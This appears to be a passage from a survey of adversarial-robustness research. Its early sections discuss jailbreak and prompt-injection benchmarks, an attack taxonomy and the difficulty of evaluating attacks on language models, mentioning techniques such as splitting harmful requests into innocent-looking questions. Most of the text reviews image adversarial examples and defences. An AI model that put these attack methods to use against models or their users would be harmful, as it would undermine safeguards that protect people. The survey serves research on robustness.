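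Researchers had many other datasets to choose from. Chu and colleagues found 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from the two years to November 2024, twelve of them for jailbreaks. Benchmarks with prominent authors received more citations, as did those whose code ran without changes. Tidier code made no detectable difference. Chu and colleagues did not assess the requests in the benchmarks, so researchers may also have preferred benchmarks with better content. Only 39% of the code repositories ran without changes. Research groups have to repair the rest themselves, so two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from slightly different tests.

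### The kinds of attack that benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks also checked which kinds of attack the benchmarks include. They built a 24-cell grid that combines four aims (obtaining harmful output, misusing the model's tools, extracting confidential information and disrupting the service) with six techniques. HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only partly, and all four concern harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test models that act through tools such as email, cover two more, so the three benchmarks together cover at most a quarter of the grid. None of the six benchmarks in the study, which include AdvBench and JailbreakBench, tests attacks that disrupt a service.

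The paper's table places InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, which contradicts its claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

The one-quarter figure weights every cell equally, although the cells differ enormously in size. By the grid's counts, the six covered cells contain 409 of the catalogue's 507 attack types, or 81%. By that measure the benchmarks largely follow the research, which is itself concentrated on harmful output. However, a benchmark can cover a cell while testing only a small share of its attack types. HarmBench includes 18 attack methods, while its four cells contain 364 types. The catalogue is also partly speculative, since Iyer and colleagues added 106 types that they considered possible but that none of the papers mentioned.

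The research has become somewhat more varied. Attacks aimed at harmful output fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that misuse a model's tools rose from 5% to 16%. Classification errors are unlikely to explain a shift this large. A language model did most of the classification, but a human check of 200 classifications found 92% correct, and few of the errors would have moved an attack to a different part of the grid.

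### Whether the problems are getting harder

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress. They point out that researchers still haven't solved the simpler problem of small changes to images after ten years.

The first difficulty with text datasets is deciding what counts as a successful attack. An image classifier either outputs the correct label or doesn't, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Someone without expertise may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. A simple rule can also count trivial cases as successes. If a user supplies a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but shows nothing new about the model's weaknesses.

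Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. They can also overstate how well a defence works. If the defence blocks harmful answers with a filter much like the judge, the judge will probably miss whatever the filter misses, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score while harmful answers still reach the user. A model that refuses everything would score just as well, so researchers must also measure whether a defended model remains useful, and no single test set covers everything that people ask of a chatbot.

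Results are also harder to reproduce because companies often change their models without notice. Some experiments have become unaffordable. A researcher can study a backdoor in a small image classifier by training one network on clean data and another on poisoned data and comparing them, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

These difficulties don't affect every problem equally. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as making an assistant send an email, and that benchmarks such as AgentDojo can measure success directly. Building a realistic setting, with tools and tasks like those people use, is harder.

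Rando and colleagues also consider several objections, including that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even when harm is hard to quantify. But for scientific understanding they recommend narrower, well-defined problems, and they doubt that researchers who can't solve those will solve the broader ones.

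Another objection is that jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier must recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that someone can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true of the average attack, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Much of the disagreement depends on which matters more. A company that wants to deter casual misuse benefits if most attacks fail, but that isn't enough where one success could do great damage. *Position* relies on case studies and doesn't measure the rate of progress, so its evidence that progress is hard to measure is stronger than its evidence that there has been none.

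### Budgets and adaptive attacks on language models

The fixed perturbation budget used for images mostly doesn't carry over to prompts. Its purpose is to keep an image's correct label the same. Bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so there is no similar reason to limit changes to the prompt. Rando and colleagues report that researchers almost never limit the attacker's input. Some let the attacker retrain the model, which would make the image problem trivial because the attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate.

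Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could still impose an artificial limit, such as a fixed-length prefix, but say the field has largely avoided such limits. Researchers can also limit the attacker's effort. *Fair ASR*, an August 2026 paper on Waseda University's list, re-evaluates black-box jailbreaks under the same budget of calls to the target model, much as researchers count queries in black-box attacks on images. This allows a fair comparison of the attacks, but it doesn't restrict what the attacker may write.

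Language-model defences also need testing with adaptive attacks, but these are harder to automate than attacks on images. According to Rando and colleagues, the original tests of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness, as Tramèr and colleagues had found for image defences. On images, an optimisation procedure such as PGD could do most of the searching. On language models, Rando and colleagues report that people writing prompts by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect how much time and skill the testers had. The lack of strong automated attacks also weakens adversarial training, because developers have to train mainly on attacks they already know.

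## Why image benchmarks became the standard

### Early work on spam and malware

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, traces research on fooling classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, attacked spam filters. These filters added up a weight for each word in an email. A spammer could evade the filter by misspelling the few words that counted most against a message, or by adding words typical of legitimate mail, and people could still read it. Before 2010, researchers were proposing filters with more even weights, which would force a spammer to change more words.

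Nonlinear classifiers, which do more than add up weights, seemed harder to evade than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive strategy they could think of got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear version. They had not tried following the classifier's gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did so on two tasks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017. In the first, the attack altered an MNIST "3" until a classifier labeled it a "7". The second used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, and the classifier's only input was how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attack could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF. Even so, 5 to 10 additions got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.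 Šrndić and Laskov, who were co-authors of that paper, later used the same kind of attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

### The turn to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the problem from a different direction. They wanted to understand what neural networks learn, and they worked with MNIST, ImageNet and about 10 million images from YouTube. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network f output that label:

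minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers who ran the search expected it to visibly change the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. For one ImageNet network, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness levels. The network labelled every altered image in the paper's illustration an ostrich. On MNIST, heavy random noise made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Far weaker adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

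Biggio and Roli write that this result attracted enormous interest, and that researchers who followed it up rediscovered much that was already known from research on spam and malware. Both men had worked in that older tradition and had a stake in seeing it credited, but the publication dates support their claim.

The new work also changed what people meant by an attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network because they were studying how sensitive networks are. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. A spammer, for example, would rather change more words than necessary to be confident of getting past the filter.

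### Why images were convenient

An image classifier takes pixels as input, so an attacker who has found the right pixel values already has the altered image. A PDF detector takes keyword counts, and a gradient step might add 2.4 to a count. Biggio and colleagues therefore proposed moving to a nearby whole-number count that still lowers the detector's score. The attacker must then build a file with those counts. This is easy for keywords, since inserting a comment raises the comment count, but Biggio and colleagues noted that some other features, such as counts of short sequences, are hard to turn back into a real file.

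Altered images are also easier to check than altered malware, which must still run and do its damage, as a careful researcher has to verify. Szegedy and colleagues already assumed that tiny changes normally leave an image's class the same, so a computer can score thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) states that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow is also an author of the 2018 paper, so this is unusually direct evidence that easy evaluation was part of the appeal.

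Attacks on images are also easy to show. Biggio and colleagues called their digits "a toy example" and included them "to visually demonstrate how the proposed algorithm modifies digits", while the PDF files were their realistic case. A reader can see that an altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but can't judge a list of added PDF keywords at a glance. This probably helped the image results spread, although the evidence is circumstantial.

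Small image datasets take little compute to train on, which is another common explanation for why they became the standard. Compute did constrain early work. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that training on adversarial examples was impractical with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, because every example required a slow search. Limited compute explains why researchers preferred CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, whose training images contain about 1,250 times as many pixel values at 224 by 224 pixels, but not why they preferred images to malware. The PDF experiment trained each classifier on 500 files with about 100 counts each, or about 50,000 numbers, compared with 47 million for MNIST.

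A dataset in common use is a convenient choice for the next paper. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences and said they chose CIFAR-10 partly because "many of the existing defenses had already been configured with this dataset". That was true of seven of the nine. They also considered CIFAR-10 difficult enough to be informative, and they added Fashion-MNIST partly because many of the defences had not been designed for it. Several of the nine would be hard to try outside images. One compresses each picture with a modified form of JPEG and another applies random swirls, zooms and colour changes, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a program file.

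Other defences depend less on images. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to recognise adversarial examples from the activity in a model's dense layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Networks for many types of data have such layers, and Sperl and colleagues tested the method on images, text and audio. Researchers therefore often chose images for convenience rather than out of necessity.

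### How shared tools fix the choice of data

Software made it even easier to choose the established benchmarks. CleverHans and Foolbox are libraries of popular attacks, so researchers don't have to program FGSM or PGD themselves. Croce and colleagues note that some such libraries also include basic defences, but not the most recent ones. Researchers using a library of attacks still have to choose a dataset and a perturbation budget.

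RobustBench, the ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, accepts image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Researchers cannot enter a defence for speech recognition. The ranking tests models against L-infinity changes, L2 changes, or common corruptions that can occur without an attacker. Croce and colleagues chose the two distances because they were the most studied in the literature, so earlier habits shaped the standard for later papers. By 2021 the project had published more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 trained models for download. A researcher can test a new model with one line of code, in which the dataset and the type of change are settings.

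The ranking also excludes some image defences. To be included, a model must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often stop only the standard attacks, so testing them requires adaptive attacks designed by hand. Croce and colleagues chose reliable scores over including more defences, but said they would relax the rules if someone found a dependable automatic test.

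### Concentration across machine learning

Researchers in other parts of machine learning rely on a few datasets too. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in Papers With Code, a public catalogue, and divided them into 133 tasks such as image classification and machine translation. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

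G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on the task used dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected value is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers use 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The six pairwise differences add up to 180, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 360/800 = 0.45. The correction raises this to 0.60.

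That was the median for the tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. Computer vision did not differ significantly from the sample as a whole. The increase was smaller for language tasks, and whether any increase appeared depended on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues also found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task.

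Attack researchers who all choose CIFAR-10 are thus behaving much like researchers elsewhere in machine learning. But Koch and colleagues measured concentration within each task, so their results can't explain why so many more people study attacks on image classifiers than attacks on malware detectors. The convenience of pixels is a better explanation. The coefficient also measures how unequally datasets are used, not how many there are, so a task with only two datasets, each used equally often, would score 0.

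### What common datasets make possible

According to Koch and colleagues, shared benchmarks let more researchers take part, because well-funded institutions bear the cost of collecting and labelling the data. They also provide a single agreed measure for checking whether a new method is better than the last. Adversarial machine learning particularly needs such a measure because so many claims about defences turn out to be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 defences to be weaker than first reported. If every defence came with its own dataset and perturbation budget, large checks such as Croce and Hein's would take far longer, and the results would be hard to compare.

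Mahmood and colleagues trained the nine defences on the same data, and in most cases with the same underlying network, then measured how many more adversarial examples each defended model classified correctly than an undefended one. Against black-box attacks, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points. Without a common dataset, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the defences or from the images.

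Common test cases can also become less useful as attacks are tailored to them. Before RobustBench, researchers usually tried new L-infinity attacks on the same two defended models for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become specialised to those models. Partly for this reason, they offered a larger collection of models, but on the same few datasets.

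### Whether the standard attacker is realistic

Gilmer and colleagues object to the rules of the test as well as to the data. In nearly every defence paper they surveyed, the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only by a small amount. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep a change undetectable, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism, because researchers in those areas had started from real attackers. The move to images drew attention away from those attackers.

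Testing only small perturbations can give a misleading picture of robustness. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's robust accuracy fell to zero, even though the digits stayed perfectly legible. They also drew a single line at a random angle across each digit. This attack required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

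An attacker who can choose any image may not need to alter one. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of clean test images, so someone submitting ordinary photographs will find an error after about eight tries on average. It would take about 17 tries with an undefended network that is 94% accurate, so the defence makes this kind of attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with parts of this argument in the paper itself. He wrote that attackers benefit most from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, so the number of errors a model makes is often not what matters for security. FGSM finds such errors reliably, even though they make up a tiny fraction of possible inputs. He also defended studying small perturbations as basic research that may later help with security. Croce and colleagues make a similar case, citing uses of robust models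 outside security, such as making a network's decisions easier to interpret. They call resistance to small changes necessary but accept that it is not sufficient.

Robustness to small changes is necessary because an attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones. But the background attack shows that a good score on small changes can be weak evidence of robustness to large ones, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that the best defences against small changes did not generalize to other kinds of attack. Studying small perturbations is therefore easier to justify as basic research than as a test of security.

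Goodfellow proposed choosing between models based on how often an attacker is likely to be present. If a fraction p of inputs comes from attackers, the expected error rate is (1 − p) × the error on clean inputs + p × the error under attack. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model has a lower expected error rate than an undefended one only if attackers who obey the standard rules supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. Benchmarks can provide the two error rates, but the people who run the system have to estimate p.

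## Experiments that compare one image dataset with another

A finding is most likely to carry over from one dataset to another when both contain images, because researchers can use the same kinds of network and attack on each. Even so, several defences that worked on MNIST gave no protection on CIFAR-10, and at least one worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

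By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject the altered images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both.

In their first test, the attacker doesn't know about the detector and only looks for a small change that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. Their second test is an adaptive white-box attack, in which the altered image x′ must fool the network and the detector together. Against one of the detectors, the attacker solves

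minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

Here ℓ stays above zero until the network outputs the wrong label, and ℓ₂ stays above zero until the detector accepts the image. The constant c sets the weight of these two goals relative to keeping the change small.

For six kinds of detector, the first test gave results on both datasets:

| How the detector works | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
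| Treats adversarial examples as an extra class | Catches 98.5% | Catches 70%, but flags 40% of clean images |
| Looks for unusual patterns in the pixels | Works | Finds no difference |
| Compares values inside the network with those of training images (kernel density) | Works | Rates the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time |
| Looks for unusual patterns in values inside the network | Catches 62%, flags 37% of clean images | Catches 56%, flags 40% of clean images |
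| Compares a whole set of images with a clean set | Fails | Fails |
| Randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether its answer changes (dropout) | Catches 75% | Catches 95% |

The detector that looks for pixel patterns worked on MNIST because each digit is centred on a larger square, which leaves the border pixels nearly always exactly 0. Nothing in the attack kept those pixels at 0, so it raised many of them slightly, and the detector picked up these changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector found no such difference between adversarial and original images. The original finding was about MNIST's blank margins, although it looked like a general property of adversarial examples.

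None of the ten detectors withstood the adaptive attack, but some forced the attacker to make larger changes. On MNIST, the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 without a defence to 3.81 against the kernel density detector, enough for people to start noticing the changes. Against dropout it rose to 3.68. On CIFAR-10, dropout increased the necessary distance by a much larger factor, about five, but only to 1.1, so the altered photographs still looked unchanged. Which dataset dropout protects better therefore depends on whether one measures the relative increase in distance or how visible the changes are.

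Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough, and that harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improve. Dropout is an exception to the general pattern because it was the most effective detector on CIFAR-10 but only the second hardest to evade on MNIST.

Another detector, *feature squeezing*, shows how hard it can be to tell why results differ between datasets. It simplifies an image and checks how much the network's output changes. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the method wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean images on MNIST and 20.3% on CIFAR-10, while catching over 95% of adversarial examples on both. The paper attributes the higher CIFAR-10 rate to the network used, which classified only 78.3% of a sample of clean images correctly and gave unstable answers on many of them.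 If so, the difference reflects a weak network as much as the use of photographs.

### Why a simple cut protects digits

Most pixels in an MNIST image are almost completely black or white. This allows a very simple defence: before classifying an image, set every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. Consider four pixels of a digit, namely background, ink, slightly faded ink and a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke, with an attacker who may change each by up to 0.3:

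| | Background | Ink | Faded ink | Edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original value | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| After the attack | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Original after the cut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacked after the cut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Thresholding at 0.5 completely removes the attack from three of the four pixels. With the standard MNIST budget of 0.3, an attack can push a pixel across the threshold only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and an MNIST digit has few such pixels. This one step therefore undoes most of the changes the budget allows, even though the budget looks large.

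Four neighbouring brightness values in a colour photograph might be 0.42, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.61. The cut turns them into 0, 0, 1 and 1, which replaces gentle shading with a hard edge. It also helps the attacker. The CIFAR-10 budget is much smaller, at 8/255 or about 0.03, but it is enough to raise the second value from 0.48 to 0.51. That moves the value across the cut, so a change of 0.03 becomes a change of 1. Using more than two brightness levels would preserve more of the picture, but it would also create more cuts that a small change could cross.

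In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured how much robustness comes from binarizing the images, which means setting each pixel to black or white. An ordinary MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 0% at the standard perturbation budget. A network trained and tested on binarized images reached 64% without adversarial training, nearly three quarters of the 88% reached by the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

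### The amount of training data that robustness requires

Some findings about adversarial training hold on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Mądry and colleagues enlarged their networks, the loss on adversarial examples fell on both datasets. Robustness requires a more complicated boundary between classes, which a larger network can learn. A very small network trained against PGD may assign every image to the same class.

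Robust accuracy differs greatly between MNIST and CIFAR-10, however. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks against PGD on both datasets and reached robust accuracy of about 90% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images, but its robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images. It still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On MNIST, robust accuracy was similar for training and test images.

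Schmidt and colleagues suspected that robustness needs more training examples than ordinary accuracy, and that the number of extra examples depends on the data. They proved this for two artificial kinds of data, each with two classes and inputs that are lists of d numbers.

In the first, the Gaussian model, every input is

x = y · θ + noise

The label y is +1 or −1, and θ is a fixed list whose entries are about 1 in size. The noise in each entry follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), so when there are many entries, the noise in each one is much larger than the signal. A single labelled example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner uses the example as a list of weights, multiplies each entry of a new input by its weight and adds up the results. Over many entries, the noise largely cancels while the signal accumulates.

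An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. Moving every entry by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise does not cancel in that sum. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the attack removes roughly ε · d · σ/√n from the total, while the signal contributes about d. The classifier is safe only if the signal's contribution is larger, which requires n to exceed about ε²σ², or about ε²√d in terms of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

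The second kind of data, the Bernoulli model, resembles MNIST. Every entry is +1 or −1 and matches the typical pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is a small number of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and classifiers that only add up weighted entries again need many more for robustness. But a change smaller than 1 can't alter the sign of any entry. A classifier that first replaces each entry with its sign therefore recovers the original input exactly, so one example is enough for robustness too.

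| Data | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian model | 1 | Between about ε²√d / log d and ε²√d, whatever the method |
| Bernoulli model, weighted sums only | 1 | At least about ε²d / log d, for ε below 3τ |
| Bernoulli model, with a cut at 0 | 1 | 1, for any ε below 1 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of photographs CIFAR-10 would need, but they do show how the number of examples grows with input size. In the Gaussian model, an input with 16 times as many entries requires about four times as many examples to withstand the same ε. More importantly, the two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty with one. Similar clean accuracy on two datasets is therefore poor evidence that they will be equally hard to defend.

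Photographs don't follow either model, but experiments on real images matched several of the predictions. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding layer into their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. Against perturbations of up to 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best known robustness even without adversarial training. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. As the researchers trained on more of SVHN, a collection with over 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

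Schmidt and colleagues conjectured that thresholding explains why many MNIST defences succeed, even when nobody added it deliberately. The networks of Mądry and colleagues had learned thresholding filters during adversarial training. This is a strong reason not to treat success on MNIST as a first step towards success on photographs, since what the network learns may be useful only for images that are nearly black and white.

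### What remains unsolved on MNIST

The 88% figure is also a poor guide to robustness on MNIST itself. Schott and colleagues attacked the same network under separate L-infinity, L2 and L0 limits, choosing the most successful attack for each image. L0 counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes.

They also tested a new model that classifies digits by generating images of them. It has ten separate networks, each trained on a different digit. Given an image, the model searches for the closest version each network can produce, then chooses the digit whose network best explains the image.

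| Model | Clean images | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with a cut at 0.5 | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Drawing model | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Drawing model with a cut at 0.5 | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network is the best under L-infinity and the worst under L0. Changing four well-chosen pixels fools it on half the images, whereas an ordinary network takes nine. Adding the cut at 0.5 raises L-infinity accuracy in both types of model but lowers L2 accuracy in both, because it reduces the L2 distance needed to flip a pixel completely. Without the cut, turning a black pixel white uses an L2 distance of 1, so a limit of 1.5 allows two such changes. With it, moving the pixel to 0.5 has the same effect, so the limit allows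 nine.

These results contradict an earlier report by Mądry and colleagues that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5, which they had measured with PGD. When Schott and colleagues tested the network at an L2 limit of 1.5, an attack much like PGD left it with 88% accuracy, but an attack that uses only the predicted label reduced its accuracy to 37%. The network's learned thresholds probably make its gradients uninformative, which would explain why PGD did so badly.

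Even the L-infinity ranking depends on the exact budget. At 0.3, the budget it was trained for, the PGD-trained network beats the drawing model with a cut, but it would lose clearly at 0.35 because its accuracy drops sharply just beyond the training budget. Schott and colleagues therefore also report the median distance at which each model fails, which doesn't require choosing a budget. The PGD-trained network and the ordinary network with a cut both have a median of 0.34, and the drawing model with a cut is ahead at 0.44.

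The drawing model's design makes gradients hard to compute, which may have protected it from some attacks, although the researchers built an attack specifically for it. In its original form, the model also doesn't work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean test images correctly.

### Resolution and the detection of attacks

CIFAR-10 images are tiny compared with the photographs most people take. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that results on them are weak evidence about larger images. At the time, the leading models in the CIFAR-10 ranking scored around 60% against AutoAttack at 8/255. This was higher than the 2018 figure of 47%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used for that figure.

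Their objection is that AutoAttack's changes are too easy to spot. They attacked undefended networks and trained a simple detector on the results. The detector breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, as in sound analysis, and looks for an unusual mix. They then calculated

success after detection = success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

Some of the results for the version of the detector that sees only the image are:

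| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

AutoAttack becomes easier to detect as ImageNet images grow from 32 to 64 pixels across, and Lorenz and colleagues report that the trend continues at 128. But the difference between datasets at the same resolution is larger. At 32 pixels, the detector caught every AutoAttack example on CIFAR-10 but missed 11% on ImageNet. So the choice of photographs or classes matters at least as much as doubling the width, and someone who compared 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images with 64-pixel ImageNet images would wrongly conclude that higher resolution makes attacks harder to detect.

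Part of the improvement at 64 pixels also came from the detector flagging more images overall, whether or not they had been attacked. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed attacks, rose only from 79.8 to 81.4. A simpler version of the detector improved more, from 71.7 to 78.5.

A good reply to the broader criticism is that detection and robust accuracy measure different things. A change that a detector would notice still counts for robust accuracy, so an attack that is easy to detect can correctly show that a network is vulnerable. AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that works, also fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, and the detector did little better than guessing against them.

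The detector also faced only attackers who ignored it. This was the easiest test in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, and detectors that passed it failed once the attacker took them into account. The results of Lorenz and colleagues are therefore better evidence about attackers who ignore the detector than about the worst case, which the ranking tries to measure. Their doubt about small images still stands, because testing at 32 pixels doesn't measure robust accuracy at 224.

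### Changing the size and contrast of the same images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images differ in subject, colour, size and contrast, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of any one property. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried to separate the effects of size and contrast by altering the datasets. They resized the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, halved or doubled their contrast, and trained networks on each version. They then ran four attacks with L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, with no defence and with two defences that smooth or compress an image before it reaches the network.

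Undefended MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were almost always more robust when the images were smaller. One likely reason is that an attacker has fewer pixels to change, which fits the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up. On CIFAR-100, however, networks did best at the original image size of 32 by 32. Pan and Zufelt suggest that 16 by 16 images lose details the network needs to tell 100 similar classes apart. On ImageNet, the attacks reduced undefended accuracy to between 0 and 3.1% at every size, so these results don't show whether size affects robustness.

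When compression was the defence, larger images usually did better under small attack budgets because more of the picture survived, but under large budgets this advantage often disappeared or reversed. The best image size therefore depends on the defence and the attack budget as well as the dataset.

The results for contrast were more consistent. Higher contrast usually made networks more robust on all the datasets where a comparison was possible. On MNIST, halving the contrast lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points at the smallest budget, and by as much as 33 points under FGSM at the largest. Pan and Zufelt think that clearer edges make images easier to classify. Another, simpler reason is that if the contrast doubles and the budget stays the same, each permitted change is half as large relative to the differences within the picture. A fixed budget such as 8/255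 is therefore a stricter test on a dataset of low-contrast photographs than on one of high-contrast photographs.

There were exceptions. Doubling the contrast sometimes reduced robustness at 16/255, and with JPEG compression on ImageNet, the original contrast did worst against two of the attacks. The CIFAR-10 results on image size are less reliable than the rest because Pan and Zufelt could not train accurate networks from scratch on the resized images and had to start from a network trained at the original size.

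DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect with the detector of Lorenz and colleagues, but compression easily defeated it on all five datasets. This is probably because DeepFool changes an image barely enough to fool the classifier, and such a small change is both hard to detect and easy to erase. An attack's strength on a dataset therefore depends on the kind of defence it faces.

### Whether defences rank the same on two datasets

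Researchers choosing between defences need to know whether the best one on CIFAR-10 is also the best on other datasets. Mahmood and colleagues came close to testing this in their black-box comparison by running all nine defences on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

On each dataset, only two of the nine defences improved accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Buffer Zones, which rejects an image unless several networks give it the same label, ranked first on both. The Odds are Odd, which adds noise to an image and checks how the network's scores change, ranked second on CIFAR-10, and Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies random swirls and zooms, ranked second on Fashion-MNIST. Each missed the 25-point threshold on the other dataset. The remaining six defences missed it on both, so seven of the nine had the same result on the two datasets.

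The size of the improvements varied more. The Odds are Odd added 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data. A defence based on error-correcting codes mostly did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and added 6.8 points on Fashion-MNIST. Nine defences and two datasets are too few to establish how often rankings agree in general, and white-box attacks might give a different order.

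The original paper on random transformations had tested them only on ImageNet. When Mahmood and colleagues applied the maximum number of transformations, accuracy on clean images fell by more than 40 percentage points on CIFAR-10, to about 48%, and by about 21 points on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that such a defence may need a different set of transformations for each dataset.

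## Experiments on malware, network traffic and tabular data

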